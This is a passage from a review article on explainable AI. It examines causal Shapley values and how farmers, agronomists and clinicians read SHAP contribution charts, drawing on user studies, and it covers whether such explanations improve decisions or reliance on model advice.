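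For example, the earlier forecast, which used rain but not temperature, was one tonne below the baseline in a hot, dry season. How much of that tonne is attributed to temperature depends on why heat and dry weather occur together.

| Assumed cause | Rain | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weather causes heat | −1.0 | 0 |
| Another weather pattern causes both | −1.0 | 0 |
| Heat causes dry weather, averaging over both orders | −0.7 | −0.3 |
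| Heat causes dry weather, always adding the cause first | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Every row uses the same records and model. Heskes and colleagues prefer the last approach when events have a clear order in time, but note that averaging over both orders is less sensitive to mistakes about the causal structure. Researchers still disagree about how to credit an effect that passes from one input to another. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) divides the credit among the causal links, to separate an input's own contribution from the part that comes from its causes.

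The user has to supply at least a rough causal order for the inputs. If the order of some inputs is unknown, the user must also decide whether those inputs affect one another or share a hidden cause. Heskes and colleagues point out that even a complete causal diagram may not be enough to calculate every effect from observational data.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid the need for an expert by using the PC algorithm to infer the causal structure from the data. The data may not be sufficient for this. In Flaxman and colleagues' simulations, effects estimated with the PC algorithm had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.48 with the true effects, worse than SHAP on all eight kinds of data.

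A more basic limitation of causal Shapley values is that they still explain the model's prediction. In the irrigation example, irrigation is the only input and the forecast for an irrigated field is 4.0 tonnes, so the causal version also gives −0.5. Knowing how the inputs affect one another cannot correct a model in which the effect of dry soil appears as an effect of irrigation.

To find the gain of one tonne, researchers must estimate the effect on the harvest itself. Georgiades and Varnava apply the Shapley formula to such estimates for a list of possible actions that the user chooses in advance. Flaxman and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate effects in new data, using simulated datasets with known effects. The correlation between its estimates and the true effects was between 0.79 and 0.98, far higher than SHAP's, although the test data came from the same families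 of simulations as the training data.

The new method did much worse on a real marketing experiment, in which a company e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome, so it could not have caused the visits. SHAP ranked this column first, and the new method also estimated a large effect for it and almost none for the e-mail. Flaxman and colleagues say that their method can rank inputs but does not accurately estimate the size of effects.

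### Using contributions to decide what to test

A contribution can still suggest an experiment. The surprising −0.5 for irrigation might lead an adviser to irrigate a randomly chosen half of a group of dry fields. Random choice makes the two halves alike on average in soil, management and everything else, so the difference in yield would show that irrigation adds about a tonne.

The sunflower study reported by Science Societies gave a more useful suggestion. Its models, based on half a century of American county records, linked lower yields to warmer and drier winters, outside the growing season. This could be because less water was stored in the soil, or because something else changed in the same counties and years. A field trial could test the soil-water explanation by watering some plots during the winter and not others.

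*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews models for detecting a condition in which part of the gallbladder wall dies. Explanation methods identified low blood potassium or sodium as a predictor. Wang, Chen and colleagues call for evidence of a biological mechanism before anyone treats this as more than an association. Low potassium may result from vomiting, in which case correcting it would not save the gallbladder. Low potassium could still help doctors decide whom to examine urgently, which matters because in one study they had recognised only 9 of 121 cases before surgery. None of the reviewed studies tested whether a model improved patients' care.

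Many recent medical papers warn about causation. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, on brain haemorrhage, calls its SHAP results "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, says that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would lead to more births.

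The warning is harder to apply when software also recommends what to do. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* describes a tool that predicts cognitive impairment and links inputs people can change, such as walking speed, to existing treatment guidelines. The paper states that its SHAP ranking is not causal. An exercise programme may still be good advice if trials support it, but walking speed's high rank adds little to that evidence, because slow walking may be an early sign of the disease.

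Contributions are also an incomplete source of ideas for trials. A researcher who tested only the top-ranked inputs would overlook irrigation if the model already included soil moisture, so researchers should also draw on farmers' and doctors' knowledge when choosing what to test. When a trial would be unethical, such as one that withheld intensive care from pneumonia patients with asthma, researchers have to rely on existing records and defend the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from them.

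## What do farmers understand and want from explanations?

A farmer might read a percentage contribution as a reason to run a trial or as an instruction to turn off the pump, and researchers have rarely checked which. In small surveys of German dairy farmers, they have mostly asked which explanations farmers like and how much detail they want, but those surveys included no percentage contributions.

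### Four ways to explain a warning about a sick cow

Mastitis is a common infection of the udder and a major reason for giving antibiotics to dairy cows. The warning signs include a raised body temperature and a high count of somatic cells, mainly white blood cells, in the milk. For *Exploring explainability formats to aid decision-making in dairy farming systems* (Girmay, Möhrle and Henningsen, 2024), the researchers invented a herd-management system that judges a cow's risk of mastitis from such readings. They showed farmers four ways of explaining its judgement:

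- a text that describes the cow's state of health in ordinary sentences
- a checklist of rules that shows which readings are within the healthy range
- a comparison of the cow's readings with those of the rest of the herd
- a time series, which is a set of graphs of the cow's readings over recent measurements

Of the 23 farmers who took part, 14 finished the survey. In *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, Girmay and Möhrle (2025) then showed the same formats to employees of companies that make dairy farm software and asked them to guess how farmers would rate each one. Thirteen of these 25 software providers finished. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

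| Format | Comprehensibility, farmers | Comprehensibility, providers' guess | Trust, farmers | Trust, providers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rules | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Herd comparison | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Time series | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The providers misjudged the time series most. They expected farmers to find it the hardest format to understand but to trust it as much as the others. The farmers found it easy to understand and trusted it least. Yet when farmers had to pick one format, more chose the time series than any other, with the rules in second place.

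Girmay and Möhrle could not explain why the favourite format got the lowest rating for trust. A graph of a rising temperature may let farmers judge the cow for themselves, so they can value the graph without trusting the system's prediction. This fits their comments, in which most praised the format because changes in an individual animal matter most for their decisions. The low rating may also be partly due to chance, because one or two different answers can easily shift the median of 14 ratings.

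Six of the 13 providers thought the rules would suit farmers best, three chose the text, three the time series and one the herd comparison. Those who chose the text expected farmers to want something short, and one said herd managers have little time. But a farmer complained that the text had too little detail compared with the time series. Two providers praised the rules partly because they are the easiest format to implement, which helps the provider. Girmay and Möhrle also suspect that rules come more naturally to people who work with code. No provider criticised the checklist, although one farmer found it unclear.

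Every format had supporters and critics among the farmers. The 2024 paper therefore recommends that systems offer several formats and let farmers switch between them, which several farmers had asked for.

The four formats present facts about the cow, not percentage contributions. Three of them compare her readings with something a farmer already knows how to judge, such as a healthy range, the herd or the cow's own past. A time series might show that her cell count has doubled since last week, which the farmer can check with another milk sample, whereas a contribution chart might show that the cell count accounts for 60 per cent of the gap between her risk and the average risk. Contributions also have a baseline, but in the herd comparison and the time series the farmer can see it on the screen. Farmers' high ratings for these formats are therefore no evidence that they would understand a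 SHAP chart. The ratings also record only how comprehensible the farmers found each format, because the survey did not test their understanding.

### How much detail, and about what?

*Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (Girmay, Droste and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 40 German dairy farmers between December 2024 and February 2025, and also interviewed eight of them. The survey described a system that recommends a change of feed, reports that a cow is in heat and should be inseminated, or warns of mastitis. In each case, farmers chose which of five written explanations, with different amounts of detail, they would need in order to trust the system. They also chose one of five statements about how much they wanted to know about the handling of their data.

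Girmay's (2026) slides about the study, *User-Centered Explainable AI for Decision Support Systems in Dairy Farming*, list the five explanation options for the cow in heat. The shortest says only that the system classifies her as in heat. Another adds that she has walked more in the last 24 hours. The only option that quantifies the change says that her movement is 40 per cent above normal and that she has spent less time lying down.

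That 40 per cent is a change in the cow's behaviour, not the share of the prediction that movement accounts for. A farmer who likes the first kind of number may not find the second useful, and the two would be easy to confuse if they appeared on the same screen.

The researchers used a computer to sort the farmers into five groups by how similar their answers were, then described a fictional typical farmer for each group.

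| Type | Farmers | Detail wanted about recommendations | Detail wanted about data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree power-user | 5 | A lot | Little |
| Detail-oriented privacy-sceptic | 10 | A lot | A lot |
| Minimalist | 7 | Little | Little |
| Pragmatist | 8 | Enough to act on | Basic facts |
| Selective privacy-sceptic | 10 | Some for breeding and health, none for feeding | A lot |

Half the farmers belong to the two types that want a full account of what happens to their data. A contribution chart does not show this. In the article on explainability that contains the irrigation example, Girmay writes that farmers may fear that governments will use their data to raise taxes or to justify slaughtering their animals during a disease outbreak.

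Selective farmers want reasons in areas where they lack experience, but not for feeding, which they know thoroughly. Explanations they don't need can be a nuisance. Girmay and colleagues point out that their results partly contradict earlier advice to keep explanations short for everyone. An option to open or hide the details would suit these farmers better than one standard chart.

The five types reasonably illustrate that farmers differ, but they come from few people, and the smallest group has only five members. The evidence on which farmers want which explanations is weaker still. The researchers compared six answers with eight characteristics, such as age, gender and confidence with digital systems, and found seven significant links. With 48 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. One of the seven also seems to be reported in the wrong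 direction. In the text, older farmers are said to want more technical detail about feeding, but the correlation in the paper's table is −0.34, which suggests that they wanted less. The typical selective privacy-sceptic, for example, is 62 and wants no explanation of feeding.

### Agronomists and a wrong diagnosis

*Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming* (Sequeira, 2025), a Portuguese master's thesis written in partnership with a winegrowers' association, included a small test of whether explanations help people notice mistakes, which a preference survey cannot show. The nine participants were seven agronomists or agricultural engineers, a researcher and a technician. Seven of the nine worked mainly with vineyards, and none took part as a farmer.

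Each participant uploaded photographs of a grape leaf, a potato leaf and an apple leaf to a prototype that diagnoses plant diseases. They received one diagnosis without an explanation, one with a heat map colouring the parts of the photograph that most influenced the model, and one with a photograph of a similar case. Some of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong.

| Measure | Diagnosis alone | With heat map | With similar case |
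|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Mental effort (1–9) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| Participants who liked it best | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Rejected the wrong diagnosis | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Of these explanations, the heat map is the closest to a contribution chart, because it shows how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. Average confidence was half a point higher with the heat map than with no explanation, but nobody who saw it rejected the wrong diagnosis. One participant thought it showed temperatures. The similar case did better, perhaps because agronomists already compare leaves. With it, three of nine participants (33 per cent) rejected the wrong diagnosis, but most still accepted it. The differences in confidence and trust are too small to mean much in a group of this size. Sequeira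 also asked participants to predict how the system would behave under slightly different conditions, which tests understanding more directly, but the thesis gives no scores for those questions.

The participants most wanted advice on treatment, which was missing. One asked, "the disease has been identified, now what are we going to do?" Five suggested adding a chatbot that could answer such questions. Participants also wanted to form their own opinion before consulting the system. A list of contributions would not have shown them how to treat the vine, for the same reason that irrigation's −0.5 doesn't show whether to turn off the pump.

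People may also trust a forecast just because it agrees with them. In *Trust in Prediction Models* (Ooge and Verbert, 2021), four professionals from the food and farming sector, all experienced with predictive models, examined forecasts of food prices. They didn't know how the model worked, which was only by fitting a curve to past prices and extending it by five years. Two of the four trusted it. Participants typically trusted the forecast more when it matched their expectations. One, for example, trusted a forecast of rising prices because prices usually rise.

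The study did not include attributions, but farmers may well react to them in the same way. If so, a chart with rainfall at the top would reassure a farmer who already thinks rain matters most, even if the forecast was poor. However, the four participants were experienced modellers, so farmers may react differently. In a later study, *Visually Explaining Uncertain Price Predictions in Agrifood* (Ooge and Verbert, 2022), people's perceptions of such a system varied with their experience of predictive modelling.

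### Would an explanation persuade farmers to use a tool?

Some farmers prefer advice from a person even when software performs better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) measured it in a representative sample of 250 German farmers in *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*. Most of them valued an AI tool for choosing wheat fungicide treatments as highly as a human adviser only if the tool performed 11 to 30 per cent better. If the two performed equally well, the tool had to be 21 to 56 per cent cheaper.

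An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiment, which the team preregistered by recording its plan before collecting the data. Each farmer made three choices between an adviser and an AI tool. Both needed the same data and took the same time. The screen showed that each one's past advice had improved a farm's economic result 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time. The farmer then moved a slider to show how much more they would pay for one than for the other.

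With these figures, the AI tool never outperformed the adviser by more than 10 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. If the later paper measures performance in the same way, most of its range of 11 to 30 per cent is extrapolated by the statistical model beyond anything the farmers saw. The top of the range is impossible when the adviser succeeds 85 per cent of the time, because a tool that did 30 per cent better would have to succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence that farmers strongly prefer human advice, but developers should not treat 30 per cent as a performance target. The choices were also hypothetical, so no farmer had to pay.

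Massfeller and colleagues discuss the black-box nature of AI as one possible reason for the aversion. They did not test it, since no farmer received an explanation of the tool's advice. Other possible reasons have little to do with how the model works:

- Farmers who were more anxious about AI offered less for the tool at the same level of performance.
- Most had had good or excellent experiences with their human adviser over the previous five years, but rather bad ones with older decision-support software.
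- Most believed that their colleagues and farming friends would not recommend using an AI tool for this purpose.

A contribution chart would not change a farmer's past experience or the neighbours' opinions. The later paper calls algorithm aversion a cognitive bias, which seems too strong for some of these farmers, because someone who has a good adviser and has used bad software before has reason to doubt a success rate on a screen.

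Farmers often make decisions together with an adviser, who may be the one reading the explanation. Science Societies' *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* notes that many American farmers rely on discussions with trusted consultants, often certified crop advisers, who are trained in matters such as fertiliser and pests. It also lists low confidence in a tool's recommendations as an obstacle to adoption, and a good explanation might raise that confidence.

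A team led by Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech asked more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America to choose between AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. The University of Vermont, whose researchers took part, reports that cost and control over data were among the strongest influences on the advisers' choices. Advisers preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual entry over highly accurate tools that required extensive data from the farm. They also wanted to adjust a tool to local conditions, edit its recommendations and check them in the field.

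The experiment did not include explanations among the features it varied, so it does not show how much accuracy or money an adviser would give up for one. The university's article discusses data ownership under a heading about transparency, so a developer who read only the heading might add a SHAP chart when the advisers had asked for control over the data.

### No test of percentages with farmers

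A brief search of preprints and the web found no experiment that showed farmers contributions or importance scores and measured whether they understood them or made better decisions. It also found none with smallholders or farmers who read little. Such a study may exist, but reviews suggest that user tests are rare. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explainable AI for satellite and aerial data, found only one small user study among its farming papers. The figure in the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers all fields. In a poster on explainable AI for precision farming, Posadas observed that the researchers themselves or unspecified experts had generally done the testing.

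Two projects come closer to answering this question. Berg's student thesis, *A Tool Combining Explainability and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Trust* (2024), reports that a tool designed for farmers increased trust and understanding in a focus group. But the tool also presented the benefits of AI, so the explanation may not have caused the increase. In mid-2025, Massfeller and Storm (2025) were still designing an experiment on what information AI tools should give farmers.

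Developers still promise that explanations will make users trust their systems. Nobody seems to have counted the crop-prediction papers that promise this without asking a farmer, but examples are easy to find. *Explainable AI in Agriculture* (Jayarekha P, Anitha H M and colleagues, 2026) presents SHAP and LIME as a way of "guaranteeing" users' faith in a system that recommends crops. Pandey and colleagues call their SHAP results "interpretable to domain experts" because the patterns make agronomic sense, but that doesn't test whether any reader understands them. Girmay and colleagues cite a yield-estimation system whose developers added explanations but left farmers out of the validation. Girmay and Möhrle cite a study of how well end users can understand SHAP and LIME, which did not directly involve farmers. Crop scientists rather than farmers rated the rice advice that Yamaguchi and colleagues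 generated from a SHAP chart.

The research gap is widest for smallholders in poorer countries, who are least able to absorb a mistake. Lakshminarayanan, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Review Report*, examined 51 studies of AI in agriculture and found that smallholders and low-income countries were underrepresented. Girmay argues that smallholders in poorer countries particularly need explanations designed for them. The German surveys are a poor substitute for research on these farmers, because 30 of the 40 dairy farmers had attended a higher agricultural school, qualified as master farmers or earned a degree in agriculture, and nearly all used digital systems. The explanations were also all written, and Girmay and colleagues leave spoken and visual ones to future research. Farmers who cannot read would depend on those, but having a phone read "rainfall accounts for 40 per cent"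 aloud does not make the statement clearer.

An experiment could give some farmers a forecast alone, others the same forecast with percentage contributions, and others a plain comparison of this season's rain with last season's. Researchers could then ask the farmers what the model would forecast with more rain. If some of the forecasts were wrong, researchers could also see which farmers noticed.

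## How do clinicians read contribution charts?

Unlike farmers, clinicians have taken part in many studies of contribution charts. Most of the researchers asked them whether a chart was clear, helpful or trustworthy. Very few asked what the numbers meant and then checked the answers.

### What a reader has to know

A SHAP bar chart for one patient has a horizontal bar for each input, usually with the longest at the top. Inputs that raise the predicted risk often have red bars pointing right, and those that lower it often have blue bars pointing left. A waterfall chart places the same bars end to end. For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, it would start at the baseline of 10 per cent, move right by 20 percentage points for lactate and 15 for blood pressure, and end at the predicted risk of 45 per cent.

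Almost anyone can see that lactate has the longer bar, but interpreting that bar requires information that is often missing from the screen.

| Part of the chart | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Whose risk it is, such as an average past patient's or a healthy person's |
| Length of a bar | Whether the unit is percentage points, log-odds or a share of the total |
| Colour | That red means "raises the risk compared with the baseline", not "abnormal" |
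| Order | That the top input moved this prediction most, which does not make it the most urgent or treatable |
| Missing inputs | Whether the chart leaves them out because their bars are short or because the model does not use them |

### Cardiologists' first reactions

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. The participants saw a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn that a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Each participant saw the same patient's prediction explained in three ways: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual explanations, and a rule with two conditions that put the patient in the high-risk group.

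Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and 14 commented favourably on how it helped them understand the prediction. One cardiologist said, "With a bar chart, you immediately know what matters." But seven participants were unsure at some point what the chart's values meant. The axis labels and units confused several participants until the interviewer explained them, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The interviewers had already briefly introduced each explanation, so a cardiologist reading the chart without help during a busy shift might be more confused.

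Participants also asked for facts that the chart lacked. A nurse wanted to see normal ranges. A cardiologist pointed out that a steep rise in some blood values matters more than a single reading. Another cardiologist found that a risk of 83 per cent meant little alone, but would call the patient at once if the risk had increased tenfold. The German dairy farmers valued graphs of a cow's readings for much the same reason.

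Haas and colleagues asked participants for opinions and did not test their understanding, but some of the opinions suggest misreadings. When asked what the SHAP chart showed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, nine participants made favourable comments. A contribution chart measures neither, and its bars add up even when the prediction is wrong. At most, an odd input at the top might make a reader suspicious. One cardiologist would consider the chart when choosing drug doses, although a large contribution does not show that a treatment would help. Six participants at first mistook the three alternative scenarios in the counterfactual table for successive measurements.

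### When the chart matches the doctor's expectations

Ten of the 15 participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their reasoning. They had expected NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, to be the most important input. One cardiologist said the chart "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This agreement was likely, because two senior cardiologists had checked before the interviews that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible.

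A chart that matches a doctor's expectations should reassure the doctor less if bad models often produce such charts too. Suppose half the models that a hospital might buy are good, and the input the doctor expects ranks first in 90 per cent of the good models and, because it is such an obvious clue, in 80 per cent of the bad ones. A match then raises the chance that a model is good from 50 to only 53 per cent, while a mismatch lowers it to 33 per cent, so the doctor learns much more from a mismatch.

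Real models with equal accuracy can also differ in how well they match clinicians' expectations. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Two types of model, trained on the same data, related survival to cancer stage in very different ways. Both sometimes predicted better survival at a later stage, all else being equal, which contradicts clinical experience. The researchers then asked clinicians which inputs should only ever raise, or only ever lower, the chance of survival, and forced a model to follow those rules without losing accuracy.

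Vallon and colleagues argue that developers should build clinical knowledge into their models, and a doctor can reasonably object to a model in which advanced cancer seems to help the patient. But a model can follow or violate clinical expectations with little effect on its accuracy, so a doctor cannot judge its accuracy by whether its contribution chart matches those expectations. A match is even less informative when developers have built the expectations in, because it mainly confirms that the model follows them.

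Researchers still use agreement to validate explanations. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation based on SHAP, and judged whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. Agreement averaged 96.9 per cent, including "somewhat agree" responses. This suggests that the staff would have given similar reasons, but it does not show that they understood the contributions or could have recognised a wrong prediction.

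### Clear to one clinician, unclear to another

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation in ALFABETO, an Italian project that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs to be in hospital. Five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors watched a training video and then judged ten real cases each. For every case they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network, which links facts about the patient by how likely they are to occur together. They rated how "intuitively understandable" each explanation was from 1 to 6. The researchers did not test whether the doctors had understood the explanations correctly.

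SHAP received the highest ratings overall and the Bayesian network the lowest. The paper reports that 72 per cent of the infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP. Among the emergency doctors, 44 per cent preferred SHAP and 36 per cent preferred the tree. Each group had only five people, so these figures must be shares of the 50 choices that each group made, one per case. One clinician could therefore account for up to 20 percentage points.

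Two clinicians rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three kinds of explanation. How clear a chart is seems to depend heavily on who reads it. One emergency doctor, who talked through the cases aloud, liked the trees because they resembled the flow charts that doctors in that specialty keep in mind.

The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues take the shorter time as a sign that SHAP is easy to use. It might also mean that the clinicians found the longest bar and moved on. On average, the ten clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions, although half were wrong, so they missed most of the errors.

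### A test with right answers

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, measured how well people thought they understood a SHAP chart and whether they knew what its numbers meant. The charts explained predictions from QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other facts. In an earlier study, a chart of contributions had not increased British family doctors' trust in QCancer, and the researchers suspected that the doctors found the chart hard to understand. The new study tested 94 members of the public as stand-ins for patients and 69 medical students as stand-ins for doctors.

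One of the invented patients, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old smoker with indigestion, little appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.9 per cent. The SHAP chart compares her with a healthy 40-year-old woman who does not smoke, and difficulty swallowing has the longest bar.

Participants also saw explanations from Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that resets one input at a time to its baseline value and measures how much the prediction changes. Half the participants saw these results as a chart and half as short sentences, such as that difficulty swallowing increased Joyce's risk by 30.793 per cent. This means the prediction would fall from 31.9 to 1.1 per cent if she could swallow normally, but a reader could easily take it to mean a fall of about a third, to 22 per cent. The six figures for Joyce add up to 108 percentage points,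 more than three times her predicted risk, because Occlusion-1 counts the full effect of an interaction for every input involved.

After each explanation, participants named the most important input and rated their understanding from 0 to 10. They then chose the meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. For SHAP, the correct description was an input's importance relative to the baseline, based on different combinations of values for the other inputs. The wrong ones were the change in risk if the input were reset, the average risk of patients with the same value for that input, and "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature".

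| Measure | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Named the most important input in at least three of four explanations | 72% | 86% |
| Average self-rated understanding of SHAP charts (0–10) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Chose the correct meaning of a SHAP percentage (25% expected from guessing) | about 32% | about 24% |

Most participants could find the longest bar. But they chose the correct meaning about as often as if they had guessed, even though the text above the chart had just described the percentages in words similar to the correct answer. The students' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent.

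Both groups rated the Occlusion-1 sentences as easier to understand than the SHAP charts, with averages of 6.6 and 6.7. But Rago and colleagues found no evidence that participants recognised the meaning of Occlusion-1 percentages any better than that of SHAP percentages.

The size of the gap between self-rated and tested understanding is hard to judge, because a rating of 6 out of 10 and a score of 24 per cent are on different scales. On average, participants did not claim full understanding, and Rago and colleagues concede that the question may have been too difficult.

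One of the wrong answers, that each contribution is a portion of the predicted risk, is nearly right for a patient like Joyce. Her risk would be about 1 per cent if she could swallow normally, so the healthy woman's risk is presumably close to zero, and the contributions add up to almost all of the 31.9 per cent. The same reading would be badly wrong for the heart-disease model, which has a baseline of 53 per cent. It might be better to ask what QCancer would predict if Joyce could swallow normally, because the answer would show whether the reader can use the number.

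Studies of other explanations have also found that people misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, cites a study of six types of output in which how well clinicians understood the output often differed from how well they thought they did. Rago and colleagues cite another study in which lay users preferred visual explanations to text but often misinterpreted them.

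### From single words to symptoms

A chart can also be hard to read because its inputs mean little by themselves. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses interview transcripts to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. A standard SHAP chart for such a tool lists the most influential words without their context. Clinicians helped the researchers design a chart that averages the words' contributions within each of 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness. The researchers also used a language model to briefly summarize what the person had said about the most influential symptoms. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants rated how easy each format was to interpret, from 1 to 5.

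| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Summaries of several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a written summary | 4.32 |

The four best formats did not differ significantly in the statistical sense, but all four did much better than the two based on words. This makes sense, because clinicians can reason about a symptom but hardly about an isolated word. The questionnaire came from the tool's developers, who called their results "very exciting" and invited clinicians to become advisers on the paper. That may have encouraged generous ratings, but it would not explain why the word charts did so badly.

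All these ratings are self-assessments. The written summaries also describe the person more than the model. A clinician may understand perfectly that someone often has intense, unexplained feelings of guilt without learning how much this affected the prediction. An automated check found that about 7 per cent of the statements in the summaries contradicted their source material.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports a similar preference among laypeople, who found SHAP charts easier to understand with explanatory text, especially text adapted to their background. The paper concludes that combining the two "substantially improved comprehension", but the study measured only how well participants thought they understood.

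Useful information can make people feel that they understand less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants rated their understanding of a tool at 5.20 on average when it came with the Centor score, a familiar checklist for strep throat. The average fell to 4.68 when the screen showed how well the tool performed. With contributions it was 4.97, not significantly different from the checklist rating. A developer who kept only the displays with the highest ratings might remove the performance figures, even though they could help a doctor decide how far to trust the tool.

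### How often do researchers test understanding?

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. Thirty-one studies measured trust, 25 looked at whether the explanation contained what users expected, and 11 measured satisfaction. Thirty-three evaluated understanding, but 17 of those relied entirely on users' own reports, and only two used questionnaires to test what users had understood.

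The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study it covers, most experts could identify the major and minor influences on a prediction but did not feel that the explanation explained the model.

Recent papers often report clinicians' opinions as well. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats, and the paper calls the survey results "a strong validation". In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave the SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses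 regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules, but acknowledges a "comprehension gap" because the researchers never checked whether the nurses read the explanations correctly.

Interviews can at least show what people find difficult. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff, all of which used interviews or focus groups. It included only studies with qualitative results, so it does not show how often researchers test understanding. In four of the studies, staff had difficulty with SHAP charts or values. One participant complained of "too many dots in the plot", and another said, "I am not a mathematician."

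These complaints seem to conflict with the enthusiasm of the German cardiologists and the Italian clinicians. The charts probably differed in difficulty, since a few labelled bars are easier to read than a cloud of dots. The enthusiastic groups also had some instruction before they gave their opinions.

Van Dort and colleagues report that negative percentages and totals other than 100 confused staff, and that decimals such as 58.6 per cent could make a figure seem more precise than the evidence supported. The review sensibly recommends whole numbers for risks. Staff could also misunderstand where a number came from. In one study, doctors wrongly assumed that a severity score used the vital signs and laboratory results on the screen, when it was based only on an X-ray.

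Clinicians differ in how much they want to understand the model. In two of the 16 studies, participants were more interested in its output. A resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works", but did want to know which factors and values to look at, and why. In two other studies, some participants wanted to understand the model as a whole, and in one of these, staff who knew more about predictive modelling were more interested in doing so.

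The exact definition of a SHAP percentage may not matter much to the resident physician if the chart only suggests which readings to look at first. But finding the longest bar is not enough for staff who use explanations to check the model's output, as they did in nine of the studies, or who want information they can act on, as they did in eight. One participant said, "What you want are modifiable things."

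## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

A doctor could misread a contribution chart and still make a better decision because of it, for example if the longest bar made the doctor notice a blood test worth repeating. Ratings of clarity therefore cannot show whether charts improve decisions. Researchers have to check the decisions doctors make, including some made after the AI has given wrong advice.

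### How to measure appropriate reliance

In the most informative experiments, clinicians decide each case alone, then decide again after seeing the model's advice. Cases where the clinician and the model agree from the start show little about reliance, so the useful cases are those where one is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose the model disagrees with the clinician's first decision in 30 cases. The model is right in 20 of them, and the clinician is right in the other 10. Clinicians see the model's advice either alone or with an explanation.

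| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (20 cases) | 15 | 18 |
| Resisted wrong advice (10 cases) | 4 | 1 |
| Accepted the advice, right or wrong (30 cases) | 21 (70%) | 27 (90%) |
| Made the correct final decision (30 cases) | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

The explanation raises acceptance from 70 to 90 per cent but leaves accuracy unchanged, because it leads to three more corrections and three more cases of overreliance. Measuring only acceptance would therefore make the explanation look successful.

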